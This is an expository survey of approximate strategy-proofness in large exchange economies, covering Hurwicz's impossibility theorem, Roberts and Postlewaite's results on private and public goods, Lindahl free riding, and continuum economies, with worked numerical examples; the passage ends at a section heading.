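# Approximate strategy-proofness in large economies, from Roberts and Postlewaite to strategy-proofness in the large

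## Price taking, truthful reporting and Hurwicz's 1972 objection

A rule for allocating goods is approximately strategy-proof if nobody can gain more than a small amount by lying about her preferences. Economists have studied this property mainly for the Walrasian mechanism, which takes reported preferences, finds prices at which reported demand equals supply, and gives each agent her reported demand at those prices. In a small economy, an agent can often gain by lying because her report helps to set the prices. In a large economy, one report should have little effect. *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies* (Roberts and Postlewaite, 1976) was one of the earliest attempts to prove this, and economists have argued ever since over the right conditions for such a result.

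The answer matters to both theorists and market designers. Theorists use the Walrasian mechanism as a stylised model of real markets and usually assume that traders take prices as given. Market designers routinely run mechanisms that compute or approximate Walrasian prices, as Watt (2022) points out in *Strong Monotonicity and Perturbation-Proofness of Exchange Economies*, and they need to know whether participants will report honestly.

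### The exchange economy and the Walrasian mechanism

An exchange economy consists of n agents and L goods, with no production. Agent i starts with a bundle of goods wᵢ, her endowment, and ranks bundles by a utility function uᵢ. At a price vector p she can afford any bundle x that costs no more than her endowment is worth, p·x ≤ p·wᵢ. Her demand Dᵢ(p) is the bundle she likes best among those. Prices clear the market when total demand equals total endowment:

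Σᵢ Dᵢ(p) = Σᵢ wᵢ.

Market-clearing prices, together with the bundles that agents demand at them, form a Walrasian equilibrium. Under standard assumptions its allocation is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other division of the same goods would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. An economy may have several market-clearing price vectors, so a Walrasian mechanism needs a rule for choosing one. The equilibrium price correspondence maps each economy to the set of all its market-clearing price vectors.

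Price taking is built into the definition of demand. Agent i chooses the best bundle at p as though nothing she did could change p.

The Walrasian mechanism is a direct mechanism, meaning that agents report their preferences and the rule turns the reports into an outcome. Studying only direct mechanisms is less restrictive than it may seem, because by the revelation principle any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism is also the outcome of some direct mechanism in which truth-telling is an equilibrium. This direct mechanism sends, on each agent's behalf, the message that an agent of her reported type would have sent in the original equilibrium. If she could gain by reporting another type, she could also have gained by sending that type's message in the original mechanism, which would contradict the assumption that it was in equilibrium.

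Much of the later literature assumes quasilinear utility, meaning that an agent's utility is the value of the goods she receives minus the money she pays, vᵢ(x) − t. Her demand then maximises vᵢ(x) − p·x and does not depend on her wealth. An allocation is efficient exactly when it maximises the sum of the agents' values. Gains from lying can also be measured in money, whereas in the general model they have no natural unit because one can rescale a utility function at will.

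### A trader who gains by lying

Let t stand for an agent's true type (her preferences), t′ for some other type she might report, and s for the list of everybody else's reports. If Φᵢ(t, s) is the bundle that the mechanism assigns to agent i, her gain from the lie is

gᵢ(t, t′, s) = uₜ(Φᵢ(t′, s)) − uₜ(Φᵢ(t, s)).

A mechanism is strategy-proof if gᵢ(t, t′, s) ≤ 0 for every agent, every t and t′, and every s. Azevedo and Budish (2017), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, give several reasons to want this property. Agents need not spend effort finding out what others will report, and unsophisticated participants are not at a disadvantage to shrewd ones. The outcome does not depend on anyone's beliefs, and the reports reveal true preferences, which policy makers may want to know.

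The Walrasian mechanism lacks this property, as an example with two traders shows. Trader A owns one unit of good x and trader B owns one unit of good y. Both have utility √(xy) = x^½·y^½. An agent with utility x^a·y^(1−a) spends a fraction a of her wealth on x and the rest on y, so a truthful report is a weight of 1/2 on x. Suppose B is truthful and A reports some weight a. Let the price of y be 1 and the price of x be p.

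1. A's wealth is p, the value of her unit of x. Her reported demand is ap/p = a units of x and (1 − a)p units of y.
2. B's wealth is 1. He demands 1/(2p) units of x and 1/2 unit of y.
3. The market for x clears when a + 1/(2p) = 1, which gives p = 1/(2(1 − a)).
4. At that price A's demand for y is (1 − a)p = 1/2. The market for y clears as well, since B also takes 1/2.

A thus receives the bundle (a, 1/2), and her true utility is √(a/2). If she reports truthfully, the price of x is 1, she gets (1/2, 1/2), and her utility is 0.5. If she reports a = 0.9, the price rises to 5 and her utility to about 0.67. As a approaches 1, her utility approaches √(1/2), about 0.707. She cannot reach this limit, because at a = 1 she would sell no x while B would still want some at any price, so no price would clear the market. A therefore has no best report, since for any a below 1 she would gain by reporting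 a slightly higher one.

The result arises because B spends half a unit of y on x whatever x costs. A therefore collects half a unit of y however little x she sells, so like any monopolist with constant revenue, she wants to sell as little as possible. A more elaborate lie would not help her further. B keeps half a unit of y as long as he reports truthfully, so A can never end with more than one unit of x and half a unit of y.

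A's lie also makes the outcome inefficient. At a = 0.9, B's utility falls from 0.5 to 0.22, although an efficient division that gave A the same 0.67 would have left B with 0.33. B can lie too. If he reports a weight b on his own good y, the same algebra gives A the bundle (a, 1 − b) and B the bundle (1 − a, b), so each trader gains by exaggerating, whatever weight below 1 the other reports. When both report 0.9, each ends up with a utility of 0.3, compared with 0.5 if both were honest, and trade shrinks to nothing as both weights approach 1. Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2018), in *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future*, warn more generally that when agents submit demand functions, the Nash equilibria (outcomes in which each agent's report is a best reply to the others') can be far from the Walrasian outcome, even in large economies, where an agent usually gains little by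 departing from her honest demand. Proving that agents gain little by lying therefore doesn't establish that the market works well when they do lie.

### Hurwicz's theorem

Leonid Hurwicz, the founder of mechanism design, published the objection in 1972. According to Postlewaite and Schmeidler, his interest in it came from the debate over socialism between economists such as Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, which was largely about whether a central system could collect information scattered among many people and use it to reach an efficient outcome. An ordinary market faces the same difficulty. Ordering traders to behave as price takers does not solve it, because nobody else can see Trader A's tastes, and an honest trader with a stronger taste for x would also report 0.9.

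Hurwicz showed that replacing the Walrasian rule with another would not solve the problem. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), written for the Nobel prize that Hurwicz shared, states that under weak assumptions on technology and tastes, no mechanism for a standard exchange economy can be strategy-proof, produce Pareto-efficient outcomes and satisfy the participation constraint. That constraint requires that nobody end up worse off than if she had stayed out.

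We can use the two traders above for a short proof if the mechanism must also accept reports of linear preferences. When both traders truthfully report √(xy), any mechanism that is efficient and satisfies the participation constraint gives A equal amounts of the two goods and B the rest. Their utilities then add up to 1, so one of them, say A, gets at most 0.5. Now suppose A instead reports x + 0.1y, as if she hardly cared for y.

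Efficiency with respect to this report requires B to hold one tenth as much x as y, so that both traders appear to value a unit of x at ten units of y. If B holds y_B units of y, A holds 1 − 0.1y_B of x and 1 − y_B of y. Her endowment has a reported utility of 1, and the participation constraint says that she must do at least as well:

(1 − 0.1y_B) + 0.1(1 − y_B) ≥ 1, hence y_B ≤ 1/2.

A therefore gets at least half a unit of y and at least 0.95 units of x, so her true utility is at least √0.475, or about 0.69, which is more than she got by reporting truthfully. If B was instead the trader whose utility was 0.5 or less, he gains from the mirror-image report. A trader who pretends to be content with what she already has gets generous terms from any mechanism that lets her stay out.

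This proof relies on the participation constraint. Without that constraint, the only efficient and strategy-proof mechanisms for two traders are degenerate. Zhou (1990), in *Inefficiency of Strategy-Proof Allocation Mechanisms in Pure Exchange Economies*, proved that every such mechanism always leaves the same trader with nothing.

### Money does not remove the conflict

In the early 1970s Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves showed how to make truth-telling optimal when utility is quasilinear. A Groves mechanism picks the alternative that is efficient according to the reports. It charges agent i an amount hᵢ, which depends only on the others' reports, minus the total value that the others report for the chosen alternative. Agent i's utility then equals the total surplus minus hᵢ. Since she cannot influence hᵢ, she does best when the surplus is as large as possible, which honest reporting achieves.

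But the payments rarely add up to zero, so somebody outside the group has to cover a deficit or take away a surplus. The Academy observes that if the participants share the surplus among themselves, they lose the incentive to tell the truth, and if they throw it away, the outcome is inefficient. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1979 that the problem is general. As Nath and Sandholm (2016) put it in *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains*, no mechanism on the general quasilinear domain is at once strategy-proof, efficient (it always maximises the sum of values) and budget-balanced (payments always sum to zero).

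A sale of one object shows where the conflict lies. Let the seller value the object at s and the buyer at b, each a number between 0 and 4. Classic results on payment rules, which *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016) recalls, imply that every efficient and strategy-proof mechanism must be a Groves mechanism. With two agents, Groves payments sum to zero only if

max(b, s) = h₁(b) + h₂(s),

where the left side is the largest total value that the object can yield, h₁ is the seller's charge and h₂ the buyer's. If this equation held, raising b from 1 to 3 would add the same amount to the left side whatever s was. But it adds 2 when s = 0 and only 1 when s = 2. No functions h₁ and h₂ can satisfy the equation, and so no mechanism has all three properties.

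A Walrasian mechanism among traders who own the goods balances its budget, since sellers receive what buyers pay. It is also efficient with respect to the traders' reports, but it cannot also be strategy-proof.

The conclusion depends on the domain. Green and Laffont had mainly public goods in view, and *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* identifies families of auctions for several objects in which all three properties can coexist. Elsewhere the failure is common. Walker (1980), in *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism*, showed for a broad class of economies with transferable utility that a strategy-proof mechanism misses the efficient outcome virtually everywhere. Hurwicz and Walker (1990), in *On the Generic Nonoptimality of Dominant-Strategy Allocation Mechanisms*, extended the result to pure exchange, where a continuous strategy-proof mechanism yields inefficient allocations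 on an open dense set of preference profiles. Every profile therefore has profiles with inefficient allocations arbitrarily close to it, and sufficiently small changes in preferences do not remove the inefficiency.

These theorems concern how often efficiency fails, but they don't measure the size of the loss. Nath and Sandholm studied deterministic mechanisms that treat all alternatives alike, with values in a bounded interval. To be strategy-proof and budget-balanced, such a mechanism must have at least one "sink" agent, whose preferences don't affect the choice and who receives the others' payments. Ignoring one agent matters much less in a group of a thousand than in a group of three, and Nath and Sandholm found that the worst-case loss per agent falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of agents. The impossibility theorems rule out mechanisms that satisfy the properties exactly,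 but they leave open mechanisms that come closer to satisfying them as the number of agents grows.

### Three weaker standards

If exact strategy-proofness is too restrictive, one can tolerate small gains from lying. One can also evaluate those gains based on what an agent could plausibly know when she reports. The literature has used three main standards, which vary considerably in strength.

A mechanism is **ex post approximately strategy-proof** in large economies if, for every ε > 0, there is a size n₀ such that in every economy with at least n₀ agents

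gᵢ(t, t′, s) ≤ ε for every i, t, t′ and s.

Under this standard, an agent can gain at most ε by misreporting, even if she knows every other agent's report before submitting her own.

**Interim** standards average over what the agent does not know. Let M be a class of probability distributions over types. For every distribution m in M and every ε > 0 there must be a size n₀ beyond which

E[gᵢ(t, t′, s)] ≤ ε for every i, t and t′, when the others' reports s are independent draws from m.

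Here the agent has a possibly mistaken belief about the distribution of reports but does not know the others' actual reports. The size n₀ may depend on m, so a market that is large enough under one distribution may be too small under another. In Azevedo and Budish's criterion, strategy-proofness in the large, M is the set of all distributions with full support, meaning those that give every type positive probability.

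**Approximate Bayes-Nash** incentive compatibility requires the same inequality only at μ, the true distribution of the agents' types. It assumes that μ is common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. This assumption lets a designer achieve considerably more. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 that, when the distribution is known, a mechanism can be efficient, balance its budget and make truth-telling exactly optimal in expectation, although some agents may then prefer not to take part. The drawback is that the designer and the agents must all have the distribution right.

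An example by Watt shows how much these standards can differ. There are N units of a good and N buyers. All but one want a single unit, which they value at 1. The last buyer demands 2 − p units at any price p up to 2. If everybody is truthful, the market clears at a price of 1 and she gets one unit. If she claims to want one unit and to value it at only 0.01, total demand equals N only at prices up to 0.01, so she gets the same unit for at most 0.01. Her gain is at least 0.99, regardless of N.

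So the Walrasian mechanism is not ex post approximately strategy-proof if the condition must hold for every profile of preferences. But the buyer's lie gains her so much only because the other buyers all value the good equally and supply exactly matches the number of buyers, and she would need to know this. If the others' values were spread out and she knew only their distribution, she could expect to have very little effect on the price in a large market. How serious the objection is depends on how likely profiles like the one in the example are and who would recognise one, and much of the later disagreement is about these two questions.

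### Three ways of making an economy large

"Large" also needs a definition, and economists have used three.

A replica economy contains n identical copies of each trader in some base economy. Gerard Debreu and Herbert Scarf used replica economies in 1963. Prices that clear the base economy also clear every replica, since demand and supply both grow n-fold. Replication changes only each trader's share of the market. In a replica of the two-trader example, A competes with n − 1 other owners of x, so her power over the price shrinks as n grows. Replicas are easy to work with but rigid, because the proportions of the different types never change.

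A random economy consists of n traders whose types are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, so the mix of types is random. This randomness affects incentives, which Azevedo and Budish illustrate with coin tosses. If the number of heads among the other tosses is fixed in advance, one more toss may decide whether heads are in the majority, however many tosses there are. But the chance that any given toss is decisive goes to zero as the number of tosses grows if they are all random.

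A continuum economy, which Robert Aumann used in the 1960s, models the limit of the sequence directly, with infinitely many traders who each have weight zero. No single report changes total demand, so nobody can move the price, and the conflict that Hurwicz found disappears. According to Hammond (1998) and a co-author, when a smooth exchange economy has infinitely many traders of this kind, every Walrasian mechanism is strategy-proof as well as efficient, and nobody ends up worse off than if she had kept her endowment.

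Watt's example shows that exact strategy-proofness in the continuum limit is compatible with large gains from lying in arbitrarily large finite economies. In the continuum version, every buyer wants one unit at any price up to 1 and there is one unit per buyer, so every price between 0 and 1 clears the market. A slight excess of demand pushes the price to 1, and a slight shortfall drops it to 0. The equilibrium price correspondence is therefore discontinuous at this economy, and in nearby finite economies a single buyer can cause a large jump in the price.

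A year after Hurwicz's paper, Roberts and Postlewaite addressed the finite case in a Northwestern University discussion paper, *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior In Large Economies* (1973). Their article followed in 1976. They accepted that announcing one's true demand is generally not the best reply to the rest of the economy. They asked how much a consumer loses by announcing it anyway, whether that loss goes to zero as the number of consumers grows, and what conditions the growing economies and their limit must satisfy for this to happen.

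## Roberts's two results of 1976, on private and on public goods

D. John Roberts published two papers in 1976 on whether large numbers remove the incentive to lie. The one he wrote with Andrew Postlewaite deals with private goods, which only one person can consume, and its answer is largely positive. The other, Roberts (1976), in *The incentives for correct revelation of preferences and the number of consumers*, deals with public goods, which everybody consumes together, and its answer is negative. (Kevin Roberts, whose 1979 theorem describes the choice rules that suitable payments can make strategy-proof, is a different economist and was working on a different question.)

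### The theorem on private goods

Roberts and Postlewaite studied sequences of exchange economies with more and more consumers. In each economy, one consumer considers lying about her demand while all the others report theirs honestly. They proved that the most she can gain by lying goes to zero if the economy grows by replication, or if the economies converge to a limit economy at which the equilibrium price correspondence is continuous.

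Convergence here means that the proportions of consumers with the various tastes and endowments settle down as the economy grows. Continuity has two halves:

- The upper half requires that every market-clearing price vector of an economy near the limit be close to some price vector that clears the limit economy.
- The lower half requires that every price vector that clears the limit economy have market-clearing prices of the nearby economies close to it.

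The upper half holds under standard assumptions. The lower half can fail, and most of the difficulty with the theorem lies there.

An economy may have several equilibria, so "gain" needs a definition. Thomson (1979), in *The Equilibrium Allocations of Walras and Lindahl Manipulation Games*, restated the property, which he called limit incentive compatibility. In terms of utility, it requires that for every ε > 0 there be a size beyond which the following holds for every agent i. If x is any bundle that i can obtain by some report while everybody else is honest, then the true economy has a Walrasian equilibrium that gives i a bundle yᵢ with

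uᵢ(yᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(x) − ε.

The definition thus compares the best outcome she could get by lying with the best she could get by telling the truth. Herves and Moreno (1996), in *Coaliciones y competencia perfecta*, attribute the exact form of this comparison, with ε = 0, to Roberts and Postlewaite.

### Why the gain vanishes

The idea of the proof takes five steps.

1. Describe an economy with n agents as a distribution in which each agent has weight 1/n. A lie moves a weight of 1/n from one type to another. If the true economies converge to some limit, the economies that contain her lie converge to the same limit, whatever she reports.
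2. Let p′ be a price vector that she can bring about. By the upper half of continuity, p′ is close to some price vector that clears the limit economy once n is large.
3. By the lower half, that price vector is in turn close to some q that clears the true economy with n agents. So p′ is close to q.
4. The bundle she gets by lying costs no more than her endowment at the prices p′, since every reported demand has to respect the budget. She would like her true demand at p′ at least as much. Her utility from lying is therefore at most V(p′), the highest utility she can afford at p′.
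5. V is continuous as long as prices stay away from zero, so V(p′) is at most slightly above V(q). And V(q) is what she gets in a true equilibrium with prices q.

The economic argument is in Step 4. At any given prices, a trader can do no better than her true demand, so a lie can help her only by changing the prices. A trader who can barely change the prices can therefore gain very little by lying.

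Replication needs no separate continuity assumption, because every replica has the same market-clearing prices as its base economy. The price vector found in step 2 therefore already clears the true economy, and step 3 is unnecessary. Rashid (1991), in *Incentives for Competitive Responses in Replicated Economies*, gave a simple proof of the replica theorem and extended it to infinitely many agents of finitely many types and to a countable infinity of commodities.

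### The two traders, copied n times

The two-trader economy of the previous section shows how fast the gain can fall. Suppose there are now n owners of one unit of x and n owners of one unit of y, all with utility √(xy). One owner of x, Trader A, reports a weight a on x. Everybody else truthfully reports 1/2. With the price of y at 1, the market for x clears when

a + (n − 1)/2 + n/(2p) = n, which gives p = n/(n + 1 − 2a).

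She receives a units of x and (1 − a)p units of y, so the square of her utility is

a(1 − a)n/(n + 1 − 2a).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 2a² − 2(n + 1)a + (n + 1) = 0, and the root between 0 and 1 is

a = [(n + 1) − √(n² − 1)]/2.

She cannot do better with a more elaborate lie. Once she has decided how much x to sell, the others' reports determine the price. Reporting a weight of a makes her sell 1 − a, so she can get any outcome available to her by reporting some weight. Her utility at the best report is √(n(n − √(n² − 1))/2), or about 1/2 + 1/(16n²).

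| Copies n | Best report a | Price of x | Gain in utility | Gain as a share of her wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approaches 1 | no upper limit | approaches 0.207 | 41% |
| 2 | 0.634 | 1.155 | 0.0176 | 3.5% |
| 10 | 0.525 | 1.005 | 0.0006 | 0.13% |
| 100 | 0.5025 | 1.00005 | 0.000006 | 0.001% |

The last column relies on this utility function being proportional to wealth at given prices. A gain of 0.0006 on a utility of 0.5 is therefore worth as much to her as 0.13 per cent more wealth.

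Her gain falls with the square of n because she has both less influence on the price and less reason to use it. If she exaggerates her weight by a small amount δ, the price of x rises by about 2δ/n, and she gains about δ/(2n) from this. But she also ends up with too much x and too little y, and loses about δ² as a result. Her net gain is largest at δ = 1/(4n), where she gains 1/(8n²) and loses half of that. Her best report therefore also approaches the truth as n grows. As Watt recounts, Matthew Jackson proved in 1992 that this happens in general under the continuity condition of Roberts and Postlewaite.

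Thomson argues that a trader in a large economy has reason to be honest even if she could still gain by lying, because the gain would not justify the effort of working out the best lie. To find hers, a = 0.525, Trader A would have to know the tastes and endowments of nineteen other people, and she would gain only an eighth of one per cent of her wealth.

The result concerns one liar at a time, which, according to Herves and Moreno, Roberts and Postlewaite themselves regarded as the weak point of this line of work. The example extends easily to a cartel in which m of the n owners of x agree on a common report. The same algebra applies with n/m in place of n, and each member gains about s²/16, where s = m/n is the cartel's share of the owners. Each member of a cartel of ten owners out of a hundred therefore gains as much as a single liar out of ten. A cartel of fixed size loses its power as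 the market grows, unlike one whose share stays fixed. Herves and Moreno proved more generally that in a generic set of economies (roughly, all but exceptional ones), a coalition's gain is negligible if its share of the population is small enough.

### Which equilibrium counts

Comparing with the best true equilibrium favors the mechanism, and Thomson remarks that it suits only agents who are optimistic about which equilibrium they will get. This can matter a lot even in a simple market where n buyers each want one unit of a good and value it at 1, and n sellers each own one unit and have no use for it. Every price between 0 and 1 clears this market.

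A buyer's best true equilibrium has a price of 0, and a seller's has a price of 1. No lie can get either of them a better outcome, so by the definition above, nobody gains from lying.

But an actual mechanism has to choose one price. *On the Efficiency of the Walrasian Mechanism* (2013) gives the opening price of the New York Stock Exchange as an example of a price computed in the Walrasian way. Suppose the rule chooses the price p when everyone is honest. A buyer can then gain about p by claiming to value the good at almost nothing, which forces the price down to almost 0. A seller can gain about 1 − p by claiming that he would not sell for less than almost 1. One of these gains is at least about 1/2, whatever p is and however many copies of the traders there are.

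So the replica theorem does not imply that a particular Walrasian mechanism is approximately strategy-proof, even along a sequence of replicas. It does if the base economy has only one market-clearing price vector. For sequences that do not grow by replication, it is enough that the limit economy has only one. Upper hemicontinuity then forces the prices of all nearby economies towards that price vector, and lower hemicontinuity follows. Later authors therefore looked for conditions on preferences that make prices unique, such as the full-support condition in *Walrasian equilibrium in large quasi linear markets* (2013).

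### What goes wrong without continuity

When the economy does not grow by replication, a trader may gain a lot even compared with her best true equilibrium. In Watt's economy from the previous section, for example, all but one of the N buyers want a single unit and value it at 1, and the remaining buyer can push the price from 1 to almost 0 by understating her value.

If everyone reports honestly, total demand exceeds supply at any price below 1, so 1 is the only market-clearing price. She can therefore gain an amount as close to 1 as she likes, even compared with her best equilibrium under honest reports, for every N.

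The proof breaks down at step 3. Although the buyer is negligible, she determines which of the many prices that clear the limit economy comes about. The price she brings about is close to 0, which is one of those prices, as step 2 requires. But the only true equilibrium price in each finite economy is 1.

This example looks artificial because it uses unit demands and a common value. Roberts and Postlewaite had their own counterexample, with preferences that Thomson describes as well behaved. In it, one individual can secure the same gain in every economy of the sequence by telling the same lie. Thomson adapted it to quasilinear utility. His k-th economy has 2k buyers and 2k sellers, and as k grows, demand and supply come closer and closer to matching at two different prices. For every k, the market clears at the first price if one particular buyer is honest and at the second if she lies.

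The importance of these cases depends on how often they arise. The result of Herves and Moreno suggests that they are exceptional in a topological sense, but this doesn't help someone judge a particular market. Watt objects that the early theorems impose continuity conditions on the equilibrium price correspondence rather than on the underlying preferences, which makes the conditions hard to check. Watt also objects that the theorems give no rate of convergence, so a designer cannot tell whether fifty participants are enough. The 1/n² rate in the replicated example comes from its particular utility functions, and the theorem allows convergence to be arbitrarily slow.

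### When everybody lies at once

If every trader exaggerates a little, the small distortions may add up. Roberts and Postlewaite also considered untruthful reports, and Thomson explains that their conclusion then requires continuity along the sequence of reported economies. True preferences cannot guarantee this condition, because it depends on what people choose to report.

The replicated example does not have this problem as long as traders can report only a weight. If every other owner of the same good reports a = n/(2n − 1), a trader's best reply is also a. This equilibrium report is 0.67 for n = 2 and about 0.503 for n = 100, and it approaches the true weight of 1/2 as n grows.

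Thomson let traders report any demand curve that some strictly convex preferences could produce, and got a very different result. Hurwicz had shown that, with two traders and two goods, the trades that can occur in a Nash equilibrium of the reporting game are those in which neither trader exchanges more than they would truly want to at the price the trade implies. Thomson proved that all these trades remain equilibrium outcomes in every replica of the economy. In the example, even with a million traders on each side, the owners of x can end up selling a tenth of a unit each for a tenth of a unit of y, which leaves everybody with a utility of 0.3 instead of 0.5.

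This does not contradict the theorem, because the reported economies approach one at which the price correspondence is discontinuous, although the true economy has a single well-behaved equilibrium. An owner of x who holds 0.9 units of x and 0.1 units of y values another unit of x at only a ninth of a unit of y. The price is 1, so she would like to sell more at that price. She does not, because in Thomson's equilibrium selling another hundredth of a unit would lower the price by about 0.09, however large n is. If the others were honest, it would lower the price by only about 0.02/n. The traders' false supply and demand curves nearly coincide over a range of prices, so a tiny change in supply or demand moves the price a long way, as it does in Watt's economy.

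The two results are compatible. Honesty is nearly optimal in a large replica when everyone else is honest, so truth-telling is an approximate equilibrium. There are also bad equilibria, in which a trader who switched to honesty would lose a substantial amount. Thomson calls truth-telling the prominent choice among the approximate equilibria because it is easy to carry out. Traders would need to coordinate on elaborate curves whose shapes depend on n to reach one of the bad equilibria.

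Later work tried to exclude such equilibria by asking what a trader could reasonably believe. In *Approximate Competitive Equilibria in Large Economies*, Jackson and Manelli (1994) assumed only that nobody reports a demand function that is dominated, given her beliefs about what the others may do. Under certain restrictions on these beliefs, the outcome in a sufficiently large economy is nearly competitive. In the published version, *Approximately competitive equilibria in large finite economies* (Jackson and Manelli 1997), a consumer may report any demand function that does at least as well as her true one in some situation she finds plausible. The paper gives conditions under which all the market-clearing prices of the reported economy approximate equilibrium prices of the true one. This answers Thomson's objection for traders who do not believe that the others' reports will match up in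 the peculiar way his equilibria require, but his equilibria remain without some such restriction on beliefs.

### Public goods and the Lindahl example

A public good, such as street lighting, is one that everybody consumes at the same level. The counterpart of Walrasian equilibrium for public goods is Lindahl equilibrium, in which each agent faces a personal price per unit. These prices add up to the unit cost, and all agents demand the same quantity at them. If people report their preferences honestly, the outcome is efficient.

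In small economies, private and public goods present the same incentive problem. Ledyard and Roberts (1975) extended Hurwicz's impossibility theorem to public goods in *On the Incentive Problem with Public Goods*. Herves and Moreno observe that the notable differences in incentives between the two kinds of good appear only as the number of agents grows.

Suppose n people share a public good that costs 1 per unit. Each has utility w·ln G − t, where G is the quantity of the good, t is her payment and w is her weight. Every true weight is 1. In the Lindahl mechanism, each person reports a weight, and the mechanism then proceeds as follows.

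1. An agent with reported weight wᵢ and personal price τᵢ demands wᵢ/τᵢ units.
2. All must demand the same quantity G, so τᵢ = wᵢ/G.
3. The personal prices add up to 1, so G equals the sum of the reported weights.
4. Agent i pays τᵢG, which equals wᵢ. Everybody pays exactly the weight she reports.

If all are honest, G = n, which is the efficient quantity, and each has a utility of ln n − 1. An agent who reports zero pays nothing and still enjoys n − 1 units. Her gain is

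ln(n − 1) − (ln n − 1) = 1 − ln(n/(n − 1)).

Her gain from reporting zero is 0.31 at n = 2, 0.89 at n = 10 and 0.99 at n = 100, and it approaches her whole payment as the population grows. Zero is her best report for every n ≥ 2, because paying another unit would bring her at most 1/(n − 1) in utility.

If everybody gives in to this temptation, the group provides only one unit in any equilibrium of the reporting game, because each agent's best reply is to contribute only as much as is needed to bring the total up to 1. The efficient quantity for a hundred people is a hundred units. If they share the cost of the single unit equally, each has a utility of −0.01, compared with 3.61 if everyone reports honestly.

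Thomson reports Roberts's result that in all but trivial public-good economies, no mechanism is limit incentive compatible. In the example, a short argument shows this for any mechanism that is efficient, covers its costs and leaves nobody worse off than she would be without the public good. When everyone is honest, the payments must cover a cost of n, so somebody pays at least 1. If she instead reports a weight of zero, she appears to get nothing from the good, so the mechanism can't charge her, and efficiency for the others requires n − 1 units. She gains at least 1 − ln(n/(n − 1)), the same amount as under Lindahl prices.

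### Why numbers help in one case and not in the other

Green, Kohlberg and Laffont (1976) drew the same contrast in *Partial Equilibrium Approach to the Free-Rider Problem*. They wrote that with private goods and many participants the problem of manipulation is "progressively less severe", but that with public goods it becomes more acute as the number of agents increases.

The reason is that all traders in a Walrasian market face the same price, which one report among many barely changes. In the Lindahl mechanism, each agent has her own price, equal to her reported weight divided by the sum of all the weights. If 99 others honestly report weights of 1, an agent who lowers her report from 1 to 0.5 lowers her price per unit from 0.01 to about 0.005. She could still roughly halve her price among a million people.

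Thomson puts this in terms of collective variables, which matter to everybody. In a private-goods economy the collective variable is the price, and in a public-goods economy it is the level of the public good. In both, each agent's influence on it fades as the number of agents grows. A trader who cannot influence the price can do no better than act as a price taker, but a citizen who cannot influence the amount of street lighting loses nothing by refusing to pay for it.

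Thomson nevertheless doubted that the difference was as deep as it looked. The two mechanisms performed similarly when he judged them by all the Nash equilibria of their reporting games. He studied a public good whose efficient cost per head stays the same as the population grows, and let agents report whole demand curves. Any level of provision between zero and the efficient one can then arise in equilibrium, however many agents there are. In the good equilibria, the others' reports make provision drop sharply if one agent offers less, so no agent gains by free riding. But these equilibria need the same kind of coordination as his bad equilibria for private goods. The two cases still differ under Roberts and Postlewaite's criterion, which is whether honesty is nearly optimal when the others are honest.

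### Where numbers do help with public goods

The negative result depends on how the cost of the good grows. Thomson notes that if the efficient cost per head goes to zero, an agent has almost nothing to save by lying, and honesty becomes an approximate equilibrium. An example is a lighthouse of fixed cost shared by more and more people.

In *Strength in Numbers*, Xi and Xie (2021) studied whether to provide a public good to n agents with independent values, using strategy-proof mechanisms, which make truth-telling exactly optimal, that never leave anyone worse off. If the cost of the good grows more slowly than √n, their mechanisms become efficient as n grows, and the expected budget comes into balance. If the cost grows faster than √n, the probability of provision goes to zero in every such mechanism whose expected budget comes into balance.

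A rough calculation explains the square root. An agent who can escape payment by reporting a low value will pay only for the difference her report makes to the decision. When the decision depends on a sum of n independent values, one report changes it with probability at most about 1/√n. So n agents together will pay at most about n/√n = √n. In the Lindahl example, the efficient cost is n, well above this limit.

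More mechanisms are possible without the guarantee that nobody ends up worse off. Green and colleagues analysed a costless project that person i values at vᵢ, which is positive for some people and negative for others. The efficient rule accepts the project when the values sum to at least zero. Under their pivotal mechanism, which is a Groves mechanism and therefore strategy-proof, a person pays only if her report reverses the decision, and she then pays the net loss that the reversal causes the others. If the project is accepted, the people it harms get no compensation.

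The payments leave a surplus, as they often do in Groves mechanisms, but Green and colleagues showed that the surplus per person shrinks as the group grows. If the values are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, the expected total surplus is about 0.2√N for N people. That is about 2 for a hundred people and 20 for ten thousand, so the amount per person falls from 0.02 to 0.002. If the mean is not zero, one person hardly ever changes the decision in a large group, and the surplus per person approaches zero even faster.

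Green and colleagues also asked what would happen if the group shared the revenue equally. Honesty is then no longer exactly optimal, because a person's report can affect the size of the rebate. The effect on reports is hard to determine because the rebate and the penalty for a distorted report go to zero at the same rate as the group grows. Assuming that each person believes the others' values are normally distributed with mean zero, they calculated the best report and found that it converges to the truth.

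Personal prices are not always an obstacle either. *Fairness and incentives in combinatorial assignment* (2026) applies Lindahl equilibrium to the assignment of bundles of objects and obtains approximate incentive compatibility in large finite economies. The allocations are envy-free, meaning that nobody prefers what an agent of another type receives. A participant therefore has little reason to pose as another type if her report barely affects the overall allocation. The allocation in the street-lighting example is not envy-free. An agent who pays 1 for her share of the lighting would rather be in the position of someone who reported zero, and under the Lindahl mechanism she can do so by reporting zero herself.

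## Economies with a continuum of traders, 1979–1997

Roberts and Postlewaite needed a continuity condition because one trader's report can move the price in any finite economy, however large. Since no single report affects the price in a continuum economy, theorists could drop the condition and ask exactly which rules make truthful reporting optimal. Peter Hammond, Paul Champsaur and Guy Laroque largely answered that question around 1980. Working out what their answer implies for large finite markets took longer.

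### Why honesty is exactly optimal

Let ν be the distribution of reported types. Market-clearing prices depend on the reports only through ν, which stays the same when one trader changes her report. Since a lie can help her only by changing the prices, honesty is at least as good as any lie, whatever the others report. This argument does not use continuity, and it works even if many price vectors clear the market, as long as the choice among them depends only on ν.

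In the earlier economy with n owners of each good, the price tends to 1 as n grows, whatever Trader A reports. Her utility from reporting a weight of a tends to √(a(1 − a)). Reporting 0.9 gave her a utility of 0.67 when she faced a single partner, but in the continuum it gives her 0.3, less than the 0.5 she gets from reporting truthfully.

### Honesty and envy

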